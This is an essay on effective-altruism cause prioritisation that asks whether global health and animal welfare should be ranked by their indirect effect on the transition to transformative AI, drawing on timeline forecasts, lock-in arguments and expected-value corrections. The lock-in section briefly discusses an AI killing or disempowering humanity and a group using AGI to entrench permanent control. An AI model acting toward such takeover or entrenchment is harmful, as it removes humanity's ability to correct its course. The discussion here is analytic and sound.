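# Ranking cause areas by their indirect effects on how transformative AI turns out

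## The argument and where it came from

People who want their money or careers to do as much good as possible usually start by choosing a cause area, a broad problem such as global health, animal welfare or the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). People in effective altruism, the movement that grew up around such comparisons, have long argued over how to choose. According to one argument, even causes that seem unrelated to AI should be judged by their effect on how it turns out. If AI soon changes the world, and the way it does so settles most of what comes after, then a charity that hands out malaria nets may matter less for the deaths it prevents than for some slight influence on how AI turns out. The same would hold for a campaign to get hens out of cages.

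Callum Hinchcliffe made this argument in *How does Animal Welfare/Global Health affect AI Safety?* (2024), a post of about two hundred words on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the movement's main discussion site. He wrote that someone "might build super strong AI in the next few years" and that this could affect most of the value of the future. If so, he thinks, most of the value of any project or cause area comes from its effect on whether AI goes well, even if that effect is "very slight and indirect".

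Hinchcliffe posted this for the EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week* (7–13 October 2024), in which members voted on whether an extra $100 million would do more good in animal welfare or in global health. The organiser, Toby Tremlett (2024), defined animal welfare in *Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week* as any intervention that primarily aims to raise the wellbeing of animals or reduce their suffering, and global health as the same for humans. Hinchcliffe asked which of the two causes would do more to make transformative AI turn out well, leaving aside direct considerations such as the suffering of hens and the price of bed nets.

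To answer, he added the assumption that whether AI goes well depends on whether states can coordinate. Animal welfare work may help by widening the moral circle (the set of beings whose interests people take seriously) and by helping countries reach climate targets, which could make international cooperation easier. But it also raises food prices and puts pressure on governments in rich countries. Global health work takes pressure off governments in low- and middle-income countries, leaving them slightly more room for peaceful agreements, though it may also enable more people to contribute to AI, whether by making chips, making systems more capable or making them safer. He slightly favoured global health. This was a hunch, as he gave no evidence for any of these effects and did not estimate their size. He remarked that tools from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes,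 might help, but that he had not checked. His answer does show that the argument can lead to a different conclusion from the usual debate, since one participant read that week's votes as strong evidence that most of the community thought animal welfare was undervalued.

### Terms and premises

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. One way it could do this is by speeding up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI that can meaningfully substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. The AI transition is the period in which developers build such systems and their effects arrive. It could end in many ways, but the argument is easiest to follow with one good outcome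 and one bad one. The stakes are the difference in value between the two.

A project's direct benefit is the good it does to those it aims to help, such as the deaths that malaria nets avert. Its indirect effect on AI is the change it makes to the probability that the transition to transformative AI goes well. Adding the two requires a common measure, usually expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives. An indirect effect on AI is counted the same way, as the change in the probability of a good transition multiplied by the difference in value between a good transition and a bad one.

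In these terms the argument has four premises:

1. Transformative AI may arrive soon.
2. How the AI transition goes will settle most of the value of the future.
3. Work in other cause areas changes the odds of a good transition, at least slightly.
4. People who choose between causes should rank them by expected value.

Hinchcliffe hedges the claims about timing and about the future ("might", "could") and does not state the ranking rule. The word "slightly" deserves some suspicion, because a slight effect on AI may not be enough, even when the stakes are enormous. A project's effect on AI outweighs its direct benefit only if the change it makes to the odds, multiplied by the stakes, is larger than that benefit. A project with no effect on AI would have only its direct benefit, however high the stakes. If the stakes were large enough, a project that made a bad transition a little more likely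 would rank below doing nothing, however much it helped the people or animals it was meant to help.

In 2025, researchers at Rethink Priorities reconstructed a harsher version of the argument to criticise it. In this version, the AI revolution is a bottleneck through which the value of the future flows, and other cause areas have no significant independent effect on the future. The only effective thing to do is therefore to make sure the AI revolution goes well. The only effective way to do that is direct work on AI, such as work on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), so direct work on AI is the only effective thing to do.

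The two arguments start from nearly the same place but make contradictory assumptions about causes such as global health and animal welfare. Hinchcliffe's argument assumes that work on these causes influences AI, while the bottleneck argument assumes that it has no useful influence. The Rethink Priorities team objected to the bottleneck argument partly on the grounds that work in other areas does help AI to go well, for instance by improving the values that people pass on to AI systems or by making countries more cooperative. Someone who accepts this objection can reject the conclusion that only AI work is effective. But if they also accept Hinchcliffe's other premises, it follows that they should rank global health and animal welfare mostly by how they influence AI.

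### Three conclusions

People draw at least three different conclusions from this line of thought, often without separating them:

- Most of a cause's value runs through AI.
- Donors and workers should rank causes by their effects on AI.
- Everyone should work on AI directly.

Hinchcliffe asserts that most of a cause's value comes from its effect on AI, but it does not follow that this effect should decide the ranking. Suppose two projects each do 60 units of good through AI, and one adds 40 units of direct benefit while the other adds 10. Most of the value of both comes from their effect on AI, but the direct benefit alone determines which is better. The effect on AI determines the order only if it differs between the projects by more than the direct benefits do. Ranking projects by this effect also requires being able to estimate it, including whether it is good or bad.

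In the comments under GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013), Nick Beckstead argued that indirect effects will often leave a ranking of causes unchanged. If solving one problem helps people ten times as much as solving another, its later benefits should also be ten times as large, other things being equal. He thought the order could change if causes differed in their "flow-through ratio", the amount of later good per unit of direct good. He proposed multiplying this ratio by the factors people already used to compare causes, such as the size of a problem, its tractability and its room for more funding.

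Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, answered with a hypothetical example. An attempt on Problem X has a 10% chance of success and would save 1,000 lives, so it is worth 100 expected lives. An attempt on Problem Y has a 0.1% chance and would save a million, so it is worth 1,000. Now suppose each person saved has a 1% chance of working on whichever problem remains, with the same odds of solving it. Solving X then creates about a 1% chance that someone solves Y, which is worth 10,000 expected lives, and Karnofsky concluded that X was about ten times better. He seems to have overlooked that the attempt on X has only a 10% chance of success. With that included, X is worth about 1,100 expected lives in total and Y about 1,000, which still eliminates Y's original tenfold lead.

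Beckstead at first called this an edge case. Three days later he conceded that it may apply where success is "relatively on/off, and extremely world-changing", and Karnofsky agreed that it applied only in such cases. Hinchcliffe's picture of the AI transition fits that description fairly well. The transition is a single outcome, far larger than any direct benefit, and projects of very different direct worth might affect it by similar amounts. If one accepts this picture, Beckstead's rule of thumb gives little reason to expect a ranking by direct benefit to hold.

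To conclude that everyone should work on AI directly, one must also compare direct AI work with the best indirect route, given each person's opportunities. GiveWell made the general point in the same 2013 post that even if one problem is the most important, a donor should consider funding another if it offers much better giving opportunities. In the debate week's *Discussion thread* (2024), a commenter who works on animal welfare raised the opposite worry. The commenter thought that anyone who wants to maximise ripple effects should choose a project for that purpose, because animal and health work both have so many side effects that summing them up would be extremely ambitious.

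### Undercutting and outweighing

AI can undercut a cause if it reduces what work on that cause achieves, or outweigh it if work on AI does more good. Either would lower the cause's priority. A thirty-year programme of malaria research could be undercut, since AI might find the drug first. Malaria nets are much less vulnerable because a net lasts about three years, so a donor who buys one today gets most of the benefit unless AI transforms the world almost at once. Work on AI might still outweigh buying nets.

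The Rethink Priorities team criticized an extreme form of undercutting, the claim that AI makes other work useless or nearly so. A reader objected that this did not address the main argument, because AI could be so important that it outweighs everything else anyway. Hayley Clatterbuck, replying for the team, agreed that the question of undercutting would hardly matter if AI always outweighed other projects and never undercut them, but she doubted that this holds in general. She added that AI may also make other work more valuable. For example, restricting purchases of the ingredients for biological weapons does modest good while know-how is the main obstacle to making them, but the restriction looks much more valuable if AI removes that obstacle.

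On Hinchcliffe's view, the nets avert as many deaths as they did before, but their indirect effect outweighs that direct benefit in the project's overall value. Evidence that nets will keep working throughout the AI transition therefore doesn't answer his argument.

### From flow-through effects to the AI transition

The general idea is older than the expectation of imminent AI. Flow-through effects are all the later consequences of a project beyond its direct benefit. In May 2013 GiveWell supposed that they were mostly good, because people who become healthier or richer can do more for others, and that the indirect benefits of a donation could conceivably be much larger than the direct ones. GiveWell cited the improvement in living standards since the Industrial Revolution but acknowledged that it had done much less empirical research than it would have liked. Toby Ord replied that showing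 such effects to be good falls far short of showing them to be large. That same month GiveWell named global catastrophic risks as the most worrying counterpoint to its optimism, and that year the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth might improve the odds of safe AI. Karnofsky, Shulman and colleagues discussed flow-through effects in a recorded phone call in August, *Flow through effects conversation* (2013). In December, *What proxies to use for flow-through effects?* (2013) addressed the practical problem of what to measure when the long-run effects cannot be observed.

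By the time of the 2024 debate week, AI had moved to the centre of the discussion. Announcing the event, Tremlett called it "a reasonable position" to hold that animal welfare and global health matter only through their effect on AI alignment. One commenter replied that votes cast on those grounds would not sway their own donations, but did not call the reasoning invalid. In early 2025, the forum post *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* argued that every cause area should build transformative AI into its plans, but expressly declined to conclude that everyone should work on AI safety. That March, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours announced a shift towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) proposed that the movement adopt the AI transition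 as its mission and take on neglected problems such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of human power, rather than fade away or retreat to its classic causes. The question has since reached people who fund and run the other causes. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* describes growing interest among animal advocates in what superintelligence would mean for animals, and tells those who hope to win over AI safety researchers that the researchers already care. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, written by a grantmaker, complains that funders outside AI still make too little allowance for short timelines, although some have raised their spending this year in anticipation of the money they expect once the AI company Anthropic goes public.

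## Whether AI will settle the long-run future, and which causes can act in time

The argument's first two premises are that transformative AI may arrive soon and that the transition to it will determine most of the future's value. But Hinchcliffe's post does not mention that the sooner the transition happens, the fewer causes have time to affect it.

### How soon

Forecasters disagree by more than two decades, partly because they forecast different things. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's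 was mid-2030. In the group's August update, their colleague Brendan Halstead gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which moved their forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" much earlier. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress by much. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update starts from an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice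 as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, so the new forecasts seem to depend heavily on a very uncertain number. The forecasters published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that these would overturn the conclusion.

METR had criticised the group's earlier model for being too sensitive to its assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one parameter, whether the length of task AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This criticism matters less now, because by August the group was giving most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. METR's own simpler model still predicted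 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

Two co-founders of Google DeepMind give similar dates for AGI. Demis Hassabis expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reported in late November.

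The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a much later date. Its expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's definition requires AGI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Lee criticises a different forecast, the *State of AI Report 2026*, for predicting AGI in 2027 without defining it, so nobody will be able to say whether the prediction came true. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) cites an older forecast that falls in between. In August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

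The panel's later date should perhaps count for less than its expertise suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the famous charts imply. He finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* projected. Todd and Naam could both be right, since forecasters may have underestimated the past 18 months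 of progress while the steepest extrapolations overestimate the next 18.

The first premise therefore looks fairly safe, since it is only that transformative AI *may* arrive soon. But none of these milestones is transformative AI as defined here, let alone the point when the future becomes hard to change.

### How an outcome could become permanent

AI can settle the long-run future only if its effects last, and the effects of most human actions fade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make lasting effects technically possible. They say that a feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature itself may keep changing. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its government might change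 many times, but which country had won could still shape everything later.

Extinction is the simplest case, since no later generation can undo it, but Forethought's essay argues that it makes less difference than people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. Failing that, he gives around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, and might be worth, say, 75% less than if there were no such replacements. He adds that an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Calling that a permanent disaster means judging an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one. So someone who thinks nobody can predict or influence how good a surviving civilisation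 will be has no long-run reason to prevent an AI takeover.

A small group could also take lasting control. This requires developers to succeed at alignment, whereas an AI takeover requires them to fail. MacAskill imagines a dominant country, company or alliance that wants its constitution to last for ever. It could proceed as follows:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
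2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by building every military and police AI to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that encode what the system has learned, in several places, so that no single accident destroys them all.
4. As later AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still keep to the constitution.

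A human institution cannot reload the original. MacAskill compares reloading it to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, rather than relying on the Supreme Court. Finnveden and colleagues think that institutions built on AGI could, with high probability, competently pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Past regimes fell because rulers died, subjects rebelled, foreigners invaded or new inventions upset the balance of power. Forethought's essay describes how each of these threats could be removed. A digital copy of a dictator would not age, and copies of him could staff the army and the police. A world government would face no foreign threat, and other governments would face little if defence became far easier than attack. New inventions would stop once society had discovered nearly everything it could.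 These conditions are demanding, because a single remaining source of upheaval might bring the regime down.

Values could also become permanent without a dictator if people learn to copy them without drift. Children do not inherit their parents' values exactly, and MacAskill suggests that much moral progress may depend on new generations replacing old ones and thinking afresh. But most future minds will probably be AIs whose values are chosen by their makers, and people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. People might also alter themselves; a religious zealot, for example, could choose to become unable to doubt his faith.

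The decisive moment could come before any of this technology exists. Suppose a world government is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last chance to prevent permanent rule might then come in the first ten years, when the government's hold still looks temporary.

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He called his treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report backed it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later covered the idea much more fully, but they mainly argue that lock-in is feasible. MacAskill argues that it is fairly likely, pointing out that people in power have always tried to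 entrench their beliefs. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209–1229, for example, killed about 200,000 Cathars, and their faith had disappeared from Europe by 1350. He also expects fast AI progress to turn one country's small lead into a decisive one.

Even so, in an estimate published by Forethought, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by only about a third this century. That includes the effect of changes unrelated to AI. If he is right, most of the uncertainty about the future's value will remain after 2100, so the second premise's "most of the value of the future" looks too strong. But the argument probably doesn't need "most". If the future is large enough, settling a tenth of its value could still outweigh the direct benefit of any charity.

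### One event or many

The Rethink Priorities team, whose reconstruction treated the AI revolution as a bottleneck, doubted that it would be a single event. They thought it might be better to picture many events spread over time and across places, with different effects in each. Research on how to build up healthcare in a poor country, for example, is probably useless if AI overturns conditions there next year, but might be extremely useful if that takes twenty years.

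They cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell as an example of a confident forecaster who was wrong. In 1951 he predicted that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would fall back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government would hold all the major weapons of war. None happened. Conventional weapons, old-fashioned diplomacy and international agreements continued to matter, even in the field that nuclear weapons changed most.

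The example is a fair warning against treating a short list of extreme outcomes as complete. It is weaker evidence about permanence, because the lock-in argument depends on AI being able to do research, run a police force and preserve its owner's values, and a nuclear weapon can do none of these. Avoiding disaster once also does not show that the risk was small.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general case for slow change. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt a new technology even after it works. On this view, knowing when a laboratory will automate its own research helps little in predicting when society will change.

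The Rethink Priorities team had written that even if AI invented cheap cultured meat, building the factories would take years. A reader commented on their post that the change might take only a couple of years, because AI could design better processes straight away, investors would have plenty of money, and companies could build many plants at once. The team conceded the point about factories but still thought that laws and social attitudes might hold the new products back.

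MacAskill's version of lock-in does not depend on a single event either. AGI-run institutions, very long lives and the settlement of space could arrive at different times. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in February 2026, he said he expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions to AI over a period of years. He also thinks the character companies give their AI systems now may set precedents for superintelligence. On this view, the habits and values of AI systems might become hard to change within a few years, while the ownership of distant star systems stays undecided for much longer. The objection therefore weakens the idea of a single bottleneck more than the idea that AI has permanent effects. It also makes slow causes look better, since some of what they might influence will still be undecided when their effects arrive.

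### The timing condition

A project can influence the AI transition only if its effect arrives before AI has settled the outcome. Let *d* be the project's delay, the time before its effect is felt, and *T* the time until AI settles the outcome. The chance that the effect arrives in time is

w = P(T > d)

and the project's indirect effect on AI is worth

w × (change in the odds of a good transition, if the effect arrives in time) × (stakes).

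If a campaign starts in late 2026 and changes public opinion within two years, it has its effect by late 2028. A young child saved by a malaria net in late 2026 will start work about eighteen years later, around late 2044. No forecast gives the date at which AI settles the future, so the table uses forecasts of AI milestones instead.

| Forecast | *w* for the campaign (late 2028) | *w* for the child's work (late 2044) |
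|---|---|---|
| Early: Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | at least 0.4 | at most 0.2 |
| Late: Forecasting Research Institute panel | close to 1 (assumed) | more than 0.5 |

Halstead gave automated coding a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, so the chance that it hasn't arrived by late 2028 is at least 40%. He gave it an 80% chance by January 2035, so the chance that it hasn't arrived by 2044 is at most 20%. The panel's median of 2050 implies a more than even chance that AGI arrives after the child starts work. The panel's chance of AGI within two years is an assumption here, though with so late a median it is presumably small. Using the Metaculus figure of 77% by 2045, the child's *w* is about 0.23, much closer to its value under the early forecast than under the late one.

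Suppose the campaign and the child's work would improve the odds by the same amount if they arrived in time. The campaign's effect is then worth at least twice as much as the child's under the early forecast, and at most about twice as much under the late one. If the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues is right, and AI settles the future as soon as it can replace human researchers, even a two-year campaign would probably come too late.

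However, AI will probably settle the outcome some time after it automates coding. If that gap is ten years, the campaign is certain to arrive in time, while the child's work would arrive in time only if automated coding came after late 2034, which Halstead gave about a 20% chance. The campaign's advantage is then about five to one. Lock-in escape velocity has the opposite effect to the gap, because the last chance to change the outcome might come well before anyone notices that it has become permanent. Strictly, *w* also includes futures in which AI never settles anything, and these should be excluded because they have no transition for a project to improve.

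Someone who moves from the panel's forecast to Halstead's therefore has more reason to accept Hinchcliffe's premise and less reason to expect slow projects to affect AI. The child's *w* falls from more than 0.5 to 0.2 or less. This matters for the older flow-through argument, because GiveWell hoped in 2013 that healthier and richer people would do more for others, and much of that takes a generation. It also matters for Hinchcliffe's own list. A health programme might relieve a hard-pressed government within a few years, but any small children it saves who become AI researchers will not start work until the 2040s.

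A slow project can still be a good choice when it is unlikely to take effect before transformative AI arrives, because the good it could do also depends on the arrival date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to high-school students and support for junior politicians, who need years to reach higher office, seem much less valuable if the date is 2027. However, the note, which is explicitly rough, estimates that work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover has most leverage if the date is two to ten years away, while work to improve the future if no takeover happens has most leverage if the date is more than ten years away, partly because humanity is then more likely to keep control. Projects that aim to improve people's values mostly belong to the second kind, so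 they might do most of their good in the slower futures, even if those futures seem unlikely.

People who take these estimates seriously still disagree about which date to plan for. A commenter on the EA Forum post *broad timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines adapts less well to short ones. The commenter is most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of the work should go to making the future better rather than preventing takeover, and that such work has more leverage when timelines are long.

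## How a slight effect can outweigh a direct benefit

Take a project that does some direct good and also changes the odds of a good AI transition. Its expected value is

V = D + w × Δp × S

D is the direct benefit, S is the stakes, and *w* is the timing factor, the chance that the project takes effect in time. Δp is the change in the probability of a good transition if the project does take effect in time, and it can be negative. Lives are the simplest unit for both D and S.

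Setting D equal to w × Δp × S gives the break-even change in the odds:

Δp = D / (w × S)

For a project that directly saves 200 lives and is sure to take effect in time, the break-even change is 1 in 40 million if the stakes are 8 billion lives, roughly the number of people alive today. If the stakes are 100 trillion lives, it is 1 in 500 billion.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose three projects cost the same and all take effect in time, so that *w* is 1. The figures for the direct benefits and the changes in the odds are invented.

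| Project | Direct benefit (lives) | Change in the odds | Total if S = 8 billion | Total if S = 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause A | 200 | 1 in a billion | 208 | 100,200 |
| Cause B | 50 | 3 in a billion | 74 | 300,050 |
| Direct AI project | 0 | 100 in a billion | 800 | 10,000,000 |

With the smaller stakes, A is worth almost three times as much as B, and only 8 of its 208 lives come from its effect on AI. With the larger stakes, B is worth three times as much as A, and the direct benefits hardly matter. The two are worth the same when the stakes are 75 billion lives, because B's extra effect on AI then makes up for the 150 fewer lives it saves directly. The AI project is worth the most in both cases.

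That lead depends on an optimistic guess about what the AI project achieves. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. They also use a cost of about $4,000 per life saved with malaria nets. At that price, saving A's 200 lives would cost $800,000, and the same sum spent on AI would improve the odds by 8 in a billion rather than 100 in a billion. The AI project would then be worth 64 lives if 8 billion lives are at stake, which puts it behind both A and B. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, it would be worth 800,000 and still lead easily.

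Greaves and MacAskill intend these figures to be very cautious, and they admit there is no hard quantitative evidence for estimates of this kind. The median answer in a survey of AI researchers that they cite put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If that were the chance, the same money would do fifty times as much. But when they wrote, the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. The field is larger now, so extra money probably achieves less.

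These estimates also indicate how slight a "slight" effect can be. If only people alive today count, the stakes are 8 billion lives and A's break-even change is 25 in a billion. That is about three times the change expected from spending the same money on AI, on the cautious estimate, so the nets' effect on AI would outweigh the deaths they avert only if buying nets did more for AI than working on AI does. With the 5% figure, nets would need to do about a sixteenth as much for AI as direct work. With stakes of 100 trillion lives, they would need to do only a four-thousandth as much, even on the cautious estimate. Hinchcliffe's claim that a "very slight and indirect" effect could make up most of a project's value is therefore much easier to believe if the stakes include a great many people who don't exist yet.

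### Where the large stakes come from

The best-known argument for counting those people comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. He thought it could support about 10³⁸ lives per century if computers could run human minds.

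Bostrom concluded that if our actions have "even the slightest effect on the probability of eventual colonization", that effect matters more than any change in the date. Even on the lower estimate, each second's delay in settling the supercluster forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He calculated that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A small Δp matters so much in the formula for the same reason.

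Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. They try to show that this view doesn't depend on humanity settling other galaxies. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, and their low estimate is 10¹⁸. Their most restricted estimate is 100 trillion (10¹⁴), which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives per century. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same number by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable.

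The estimates grow so quickly because the expected number of future people depends heavily on the largest possibilities. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves it. But a 1% chance that the future holds a trillion people per century for 100 million years, rather than 10 billion per century for one million years, makes it about a hundred times larger.

All these figures count a future life as worth as much as a present one, and treat creating a good life as a benefit. If only people alive now count, Bostrom thought the main loss from sudden extinction would be about 40 years of life per person. He judged this loss comparable to those from world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but not "completely dominating". The first column of totals in the example roughly fits this view. But he added that some people alive today might survive to enjoy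 the benefits of very advanced technology. If those benefits were vast enough, even a 1% chance of receiving them could make the stakes enormous again.

The number of future lives also overstates the stakes if a bad transition would still leave a civilisation with some value. MacAskill suggested that the existence of other civilisations might make extinction 75% less bad. If the remaining value made a bad transition less bad by the same proportion, the stakes would fall from 100 trillion lives to 25 trillion. A would then be worth 25,200 lives and B 75,050, so B would still rank above A.

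### Why critics shrink the stakes

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but he objects to the arithmetic. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that people who survive one danger still have to survive the next. Avoiding a catastrophe this century therefore secures only the lives we can expect to follow given the risks in every later century, rather than all 100 trillion.

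Suppose that the risk of extinction is *r* in each century and that each surviving century has 10 billion lives. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these up over a very long future gives

expected future lives ≈ 10 billion × (1 − r) / r

A risk of 20% per century reduces the expected number of future lives from 100 trillion to 40 billion. A risk of 1% reduces it to about a trillion, and 0.1% to about 10 trillion. Counterintuitively, getting through the present danger is therefore worth less if one expects the future to be more dangerous.

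Thorstad shows how much this can matter using Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost of reducing extinction risk from biological threats. In one of their models, a year of life costs $18–$50. Thorstad counts the other risks humanity faces and assumes that the spending reduces biological risk only in this century. The cost then rises to $1,800–$5,000 if total risk is 1% per century, and to $35,000–$100,000 if it is 20%. He puts the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life.

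Thorstad's other correction concerns birth rates. Estimates such as 100 trillion assume that the population stays high, but most demographers expect it to peak this century and then decline. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which births settle at 1.66 per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020) offers a correction based on a different worry, that people's influence on the future fades. It considers a project that makes some good state of the world more likely. Eventually something happens that makes the project irrelevant. A later disaster might destroy what it achieved, or the good state might have come about anyway. If such events occur at a rate of *r* per year, the chance that the project still matters after *t* years is e^(−rt).

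With a steady 100 million lives a year (10 billion a century), adding up these chances over all future years gives stakes of 100 million lives divided by *r*. This is much simpler than Tarsney's main model, in which people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending on preventing extinction does more good than spending on public health only if the rate is below about 0.0135% per year. Thorstad reran the model with each colony taking a thousand years to mature before sending out settlers, and found that the rate had to be almost ten times lower.

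Applied to the invented projects, the corrections give these totals:

| Assumption | S | Cause A | Cause B | Direct AI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100 trillion | 100,200 | 300,050 | 10,000,000 |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% per century | 10 trillion | 10,200 | 30,050 | 1,000,000 |
| Extinction risk of 1% per century | 1 trillion | 1,200 | 3,050 | 100,000 |
| Extinction risk of 20% per century | 40 billion | 240 | 170 | 4,000 |
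| Low birth rates | 30 billion | 230 | 140 | 3,000 |
| Influence fades at 0.1% per year | 100 billion | 300 | 350 | 10,000 |
| Influence fades at 1% per year | 10 billion | 210 | 80 | 1,000 |

A moves back ahead of B if the stakes fall below 75 billion lives, which happens if extinction risk stays above about 12% per century or if the effects of a good transition last less than about 750 years on average. The AI project keeps its lead under every correction in the table, but that is because of the effect size invented for it. With the cautious estimate of 8 in a billion, it would lead A only if the stakes were above about 29 billion lives, so the low-birth-rate correction would leave the two almost level.

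How far to accept the corrections depends partly on the argument's second premise. Thorstad's 20% is close to what several researchers estimate for *this* century, but the stakes shrink to 40 billion only if the risk stays that high in later centuries. The Time of Perils Hypothesis, as Thorstad calls it, holds that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If so, the stakes remain large, but Thorstad thinks there are reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Someone who believes that a good AI transition would settle the future for the better has more or less accepted it, since a future that could still end in any later century isn't settled. In Tarsney's terms, lock-in means that *r* is close to zero, so the case for large stakes is only as strong as the case for lock-in.

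The birth-rate correction seems weaker here. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his projections, and human birth rates are weak evidence of how many there might be. He accepts that digital populations designed to value expansion might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. He also leaves out catastrophes that fall short of extinction, which include many feared AI outcomes.

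A small chance of very large stakes can also favour B. Suppose someone is nearly sure that only 30 billion more people will ever live, but allows a 1-in-2,200 chance that the number will be 100 trillion. The expected number is then about 75 billion, which is enough to make B as good as A, and any larger chance makes B better. This assumes that each project improves the odds by the same amount in both cases. Thorstad objects to a similar assumption in the biosecurity estimate, which averages risk and future lives separately although riskier futures contain fewer lives.

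A ranking that depends on a 1-in-2,200 chance won't persuade everyone. The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) concludes that the case for focusing on the far future looks robust if one maximises expected value. But it also finds that, on some plausible views of the world, that case depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and some philosophers reject such gambles on principle.

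### What a ranking needs

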